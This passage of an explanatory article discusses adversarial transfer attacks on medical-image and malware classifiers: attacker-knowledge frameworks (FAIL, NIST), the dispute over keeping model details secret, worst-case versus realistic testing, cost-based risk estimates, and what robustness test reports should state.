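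Extra attempts also help less when a failure can expose the attacker. Suppose each attempt independently has a 20% chance of success, but each failure carries a 10% risk of an audit that ends the fraud. That risk lowers the clinic's chance of succeeding within 20 attempts from 98.8% to about 71%. In the threat model of Richards and colleagues, the first failure alerts the defender, so the attacker has only the first attempt's 20% chance.

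An attacker with one chance can't rely on a success rate averaged across possible victims. Suppose attacks from surrogate A fool every likely victim on 35% of images. Attacks from surrogate B fool half of the victims on 80% of images and the other half on none, for an average of 40%. An attacker who needs a success rate of at least 30% should choose A, although B has the better average. In a test on part of ImageNet, Richards and colleagues found especially large variation when the models shared 25 classes or fewer. The average is therefore least reliable for attackers who know little about the victim's labels.

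Richards and colleagues give an attacker a chance only in a campaign, which can include many images. A patient may have only a single picture, and even if they knew that the attack worked on 35% of faces, it would still have a 65% chance of failing on theirs. The average success rate is more useful to an insurer estimating its losses from many attackers.

### Describing what the attacker knows

The terms "white-box" and "black-box" are too broad to distinguish these attackers. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, describe an attacker by four properties, whose initials give their framework its name:

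- Features: which of the victim's input values does the attacker know?
- Algorithm: does the attacker know the type of model, how its owner trained it, and its parameters?
- Instances: how much of the victim's training data does the attacker have, and is it enough to train a good classifier?
- Leverage: which features can the attacker change, and what side effects do the changes have?

The experiment varied one property at a time in a targeted attack on a handwritten-digit classifier, with 100 attempts per test. The table compares the attack's success on the attacker's own model with its success on the victim model.

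| Limit on the attacker | Success on own model | Success on victim |
|---|---|---|
| **None (white-box)** | 80% | 80% |
| **Can't see the images' borders (two widths)** | 67% and 86% | 3% and 7% |
| **Surrogate has one layer fewer** | 99% | 10% |
| **Surrogate has half as many neurons in its fully connected hidden layers** | 82% | 20% |
| **Has only 70% of the victim's training images** | 93% | 18% |
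| **Can change only 18% of each image** | 80% | 4% |

Success on the surrogate was a very poor predictor of success on the victim. Judging by the surrogate, the attacker with the smaller network would have expected 99 successes in 100 attempts, but got ten. An earlier study reported success rates above 80% for the same attack when the victim's training data was unknown. Suciu and colleagues think the way that study built the attacker's training set made the surrogate unusually similar to the victim. Their own results come from one small network and one attack, so the percentages don't apply to X-rays or malware. The large effects of hidden features and limited leverage are still relevant to malware, where vendors hide some features and attackers can't change others.

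*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, covers a much wider range of attacks, including poisoning training data and stealing private information. It classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The six capabilities include controlling the inputs to a finished model, which every transfer attack needs, and sending queries. For attackers with partial knowledge, which it calls grey-box, the taxonomy refers readers to FAIL.

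NIST's black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to query it. The patient and the malware author could both fit this description, although only the malware author gets answers, and can get as many as they like. Researchers also use the term differently. Nasr and colleagues call their attacker black-box even though the attacker has the architecture and training code, which would make the attacker grey-box in NIST's terms.

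NIST's categories are useful for classifying the attack in a study, while FAIL is more useful for designing an experiment. FAIL treats a query limit as a separate constraint on the attacker's budget. Neither framework specifically covers differences between label lists or the consequences of a failed attempt, so researchers have to add these themselves.

### The dispute over secrecy

If attacks transfer less well when the attacker knows less, developers have a reason to withhold information. Bortsova and colleagues advise makers of medical systems to keep secret the architecture, the starting weights, the names of public data sets they used, and details of patients, scanners and protocols. They also suggest using custom networks instead of popular ones, and random starting weights instead of pretrained ones, if this doesn't reduce performance much. Makers should still disclose how they tested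 the system, because otherwise its safety would be harder to establish.

Carlini and colleagues start from Kerckhoffs' principle and accept only small secrets that the defender can easily replace and that attackers can't extract with queries. A cryptographic key can meet these conditions, but a fixed list of random numbers added to a model's outputs would be a bad secret because an attacker could work out the numbers by comparing the outputs with the ones they expected.

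The two positions are largely compatible, because Bortsova and colleagues recommend secrecy only in addition to explicit defences, and Carlini and colleagues mainly object to relying on secrecy when judging whether a defence works. A developer can follow both by withholding details of the system but testing it as if the details had leaked. How much protection secrecy gives in practice is still disputed, and depends on the attacker.

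Keeping the algorithm secret probably works well against a patient, who can't inspect the hospital's model. It works much less well against a malware author who has bought the product, as the analysis of Cylance's model showed. Security companies therefore often hide features instead of the algorithm, according to Suciu and colleagues. For example, if a vendor computes a file's reputation score on its own servers, a customer can't take the product apart to learn how the score is calculated.

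Suciu and colleagues also tested hiding features from the attacker in a poisoning attack, which tampered with the training data of an Android malware detector. An attacker who knew 20% of the features succeeded 79% of the time on their own model but only 3% of the time on the real detector. The result is indirect evidence about transfer attacks on a finished model, because those attacks don't change the training data.

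The Gmail study tested secrets against an attacker who can send queries. When the private model read different parts of a file than the public model did, Nasr and colleagues could narrow down which parts by sending files with shifted contents and observing the answers. That secret fails the second condition set by Carlini and colleagues. The secret key that Google adopted comes closer to meeting both conditions, but replacing it would require retraining the network, which learned from files scrambled with the old key.

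### Worst-case and realistic tests

Carlini and colleagues explain why ordinary testing can't replace a worst-case test. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a test with a million random inputs has less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker deliberately searches for inputs that cause one. A white-box test imitates this search by an attacker who knows as much as possible about the system.

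A model that withstands every strong white-box attack testers can devise will probably also withstand less informed attackers who are allowed the same changes. If it fails, the test doesn't show whether a patient or a billing clerk could succeed. A realistic test estimates their chances, but its result becomes unreliable once the attacker learns more than the testers assumed.

The right test depends on who needs the answer. A hospital with an internal pain classifier mainly wants to know whether patients could manipulate it. An antivirus maker has to consider what happens after somebody extracts the model, because thousands of strangers have a copy of the product. Bortsova and colleagues recommend realistic tests for a company that privately evaluates a closed product, and say these may exclude attackers with complete knowledge. Excluding these attackers would be risky for a product that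 many hospitals install, since a leak at one could expose all of the hospitals.

Testers who run both white-box and transfer attacks can also catch mistakes. A white-box attack should do at least as well as a transfer attack with the same budget. If it does worse, the testers probably ran it badly, or the defence distorts the gradients without removing the weakness. In either case, the white-box result alone would make the model look safer than it is.

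### Managing the risk without a robust model

Even a model that fails the worst-case test may not need replacing. Raff and colleagues estimate risk as the probability of an attack multiplied by its cost, and compare it with the accuracy that a more robust model would lose. Let $A$ be the ordinary model's accuracy, $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks, and $z$ the loss of accuracy from making the model robust. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model errs on attacked inputs only as often as on any others. If all errors cost the same, the two models do equally well when

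$$z = A\,p$$

For a model with 95% accuracy and attacks on 1% of inputs, $z$ is 0.95 percentage points. The robust model is worth having only if its accuracy is above 94.05%, even ignoring the extra cost of training it.

Transfer attacks weaken the case for a robust model because many of them fail. If the ordinary model mislabeled only 35% of attacked inputs, the robust one could lose no more than 0.3 points of accuracy and still be worthwhile. The case is stronger when each successful attack does more harm. In the Gmail tests, adversarial training against ten changed bytes lowered accuracy from 99% to 97%. By the formula, this would be worthwhile only if at least about 2% of files were attacks. But if a successful attack did 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error, one attack in about 5,000 files would be enough. These figures assume complete protection, which adversarial training did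 not provide.

Nobody knows $p$ for hospitals or email services, and Raff and colleagues base their ratings on judgement. They suggest carefully checking a random sample of predictions to set an upper limit on $p$. If experts examined 300 random cases and found no attack, the true share would probably be below 1%. This only works if the experts can recognise an attack, and a limit of 1% is still too high to settle the Gmail example.

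Other measures make attacks harder without changing the model. An owner can require users to register before they get predictions, add human-written rules, or retrain the model regularly so that a finished attack loses its value. Raff and colleagues illustrate the advantage of such measures with a fraud against a Chinese government tax office that used face recognition to approve invoices. The fraudsters used stolen photographs and deepfakes to obtain $77 million. In-person registration and a cryptographic key for each user would have protected the office better than face recognition.

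Similar measures would affect the five attackers differently. A hospital could take the pain pictures itself, which would stop a patient from altering pixels. An insurer could ask for a second examination before it pays for expensive treatment. Digital signatures on scans would expose an intruder's changes if the receiving software checked the signatures, but would not stop a clinic from altering an image before signing it. Registration does little against a malware author, who can buy the product. In the Cylance case, Raff and colleagues considered robust machine learning one of the few workable remedies.

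They also recommend robust models for governments, banks and companies whose models other businesses build into their products. They see little sign of adversarial attacks on hospitals and consider ransomware the more pressing problem there. They expect this to change, because adversarial attacks will become relatively easier as organisations fix their other weaknesses.

Their claim that attackers with imperfect knowledge succeed at most 33% of the time needs more caution. They cite experiments by Richards and colleagues, including Raff, but those experiments measured how far accuracy fell on standard image sets, and one combination lowered it by 35 points. Nasr and colleagues came close to white-box results by attacking many surrogates at once, so a low success rate in one experiment is not a safe limit for a different attacker.

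### What a test report should state

A hospital or security company can use a test only if it can tell which attacker the test represents. Bortsova and colleagues found that published studies of medical images had not stated an explicit threat model, and that some had left out settings of their attacks. A useful report on a clinical or malware classifier would state:

- who the attacker is, which wrong result they want, and whether the test looks for the worst case or estimates this attacker's chances;
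- where the surrogate's training data came from, how many examples there were, and how many the victim shared;
- how the two lists of labels correspond, including different definitions behind the same name;
- what the models shared in architecture, starting weights and preprocessing;
- how many answers from the victim the attacker used, including any used to build or choose the surrogate;
- how many real attempts the attacker gets, whether they are independent, and what happens after a failure;
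- which changes the attacker may make, and how the testers checked that an image still looked normal or a file still worked;
- how often the victim was wrong before the attack, and how often it was wrong after random changes of the same size;
- how much the results varied between victims, inputs and training runs, as well as the average;
- whether the test covered one model or the complete system, with the version and date.

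A company doesn't have to publish the attacks and settings it used in a private evaluation of a closed product, and Bortsova and colleagues advise against doing so. The regulator or hospital that relies on the result would still need to see them, because a maker that tested only attacks built on a weak surrogate could otherwise report a reassuringly low attack success rate.
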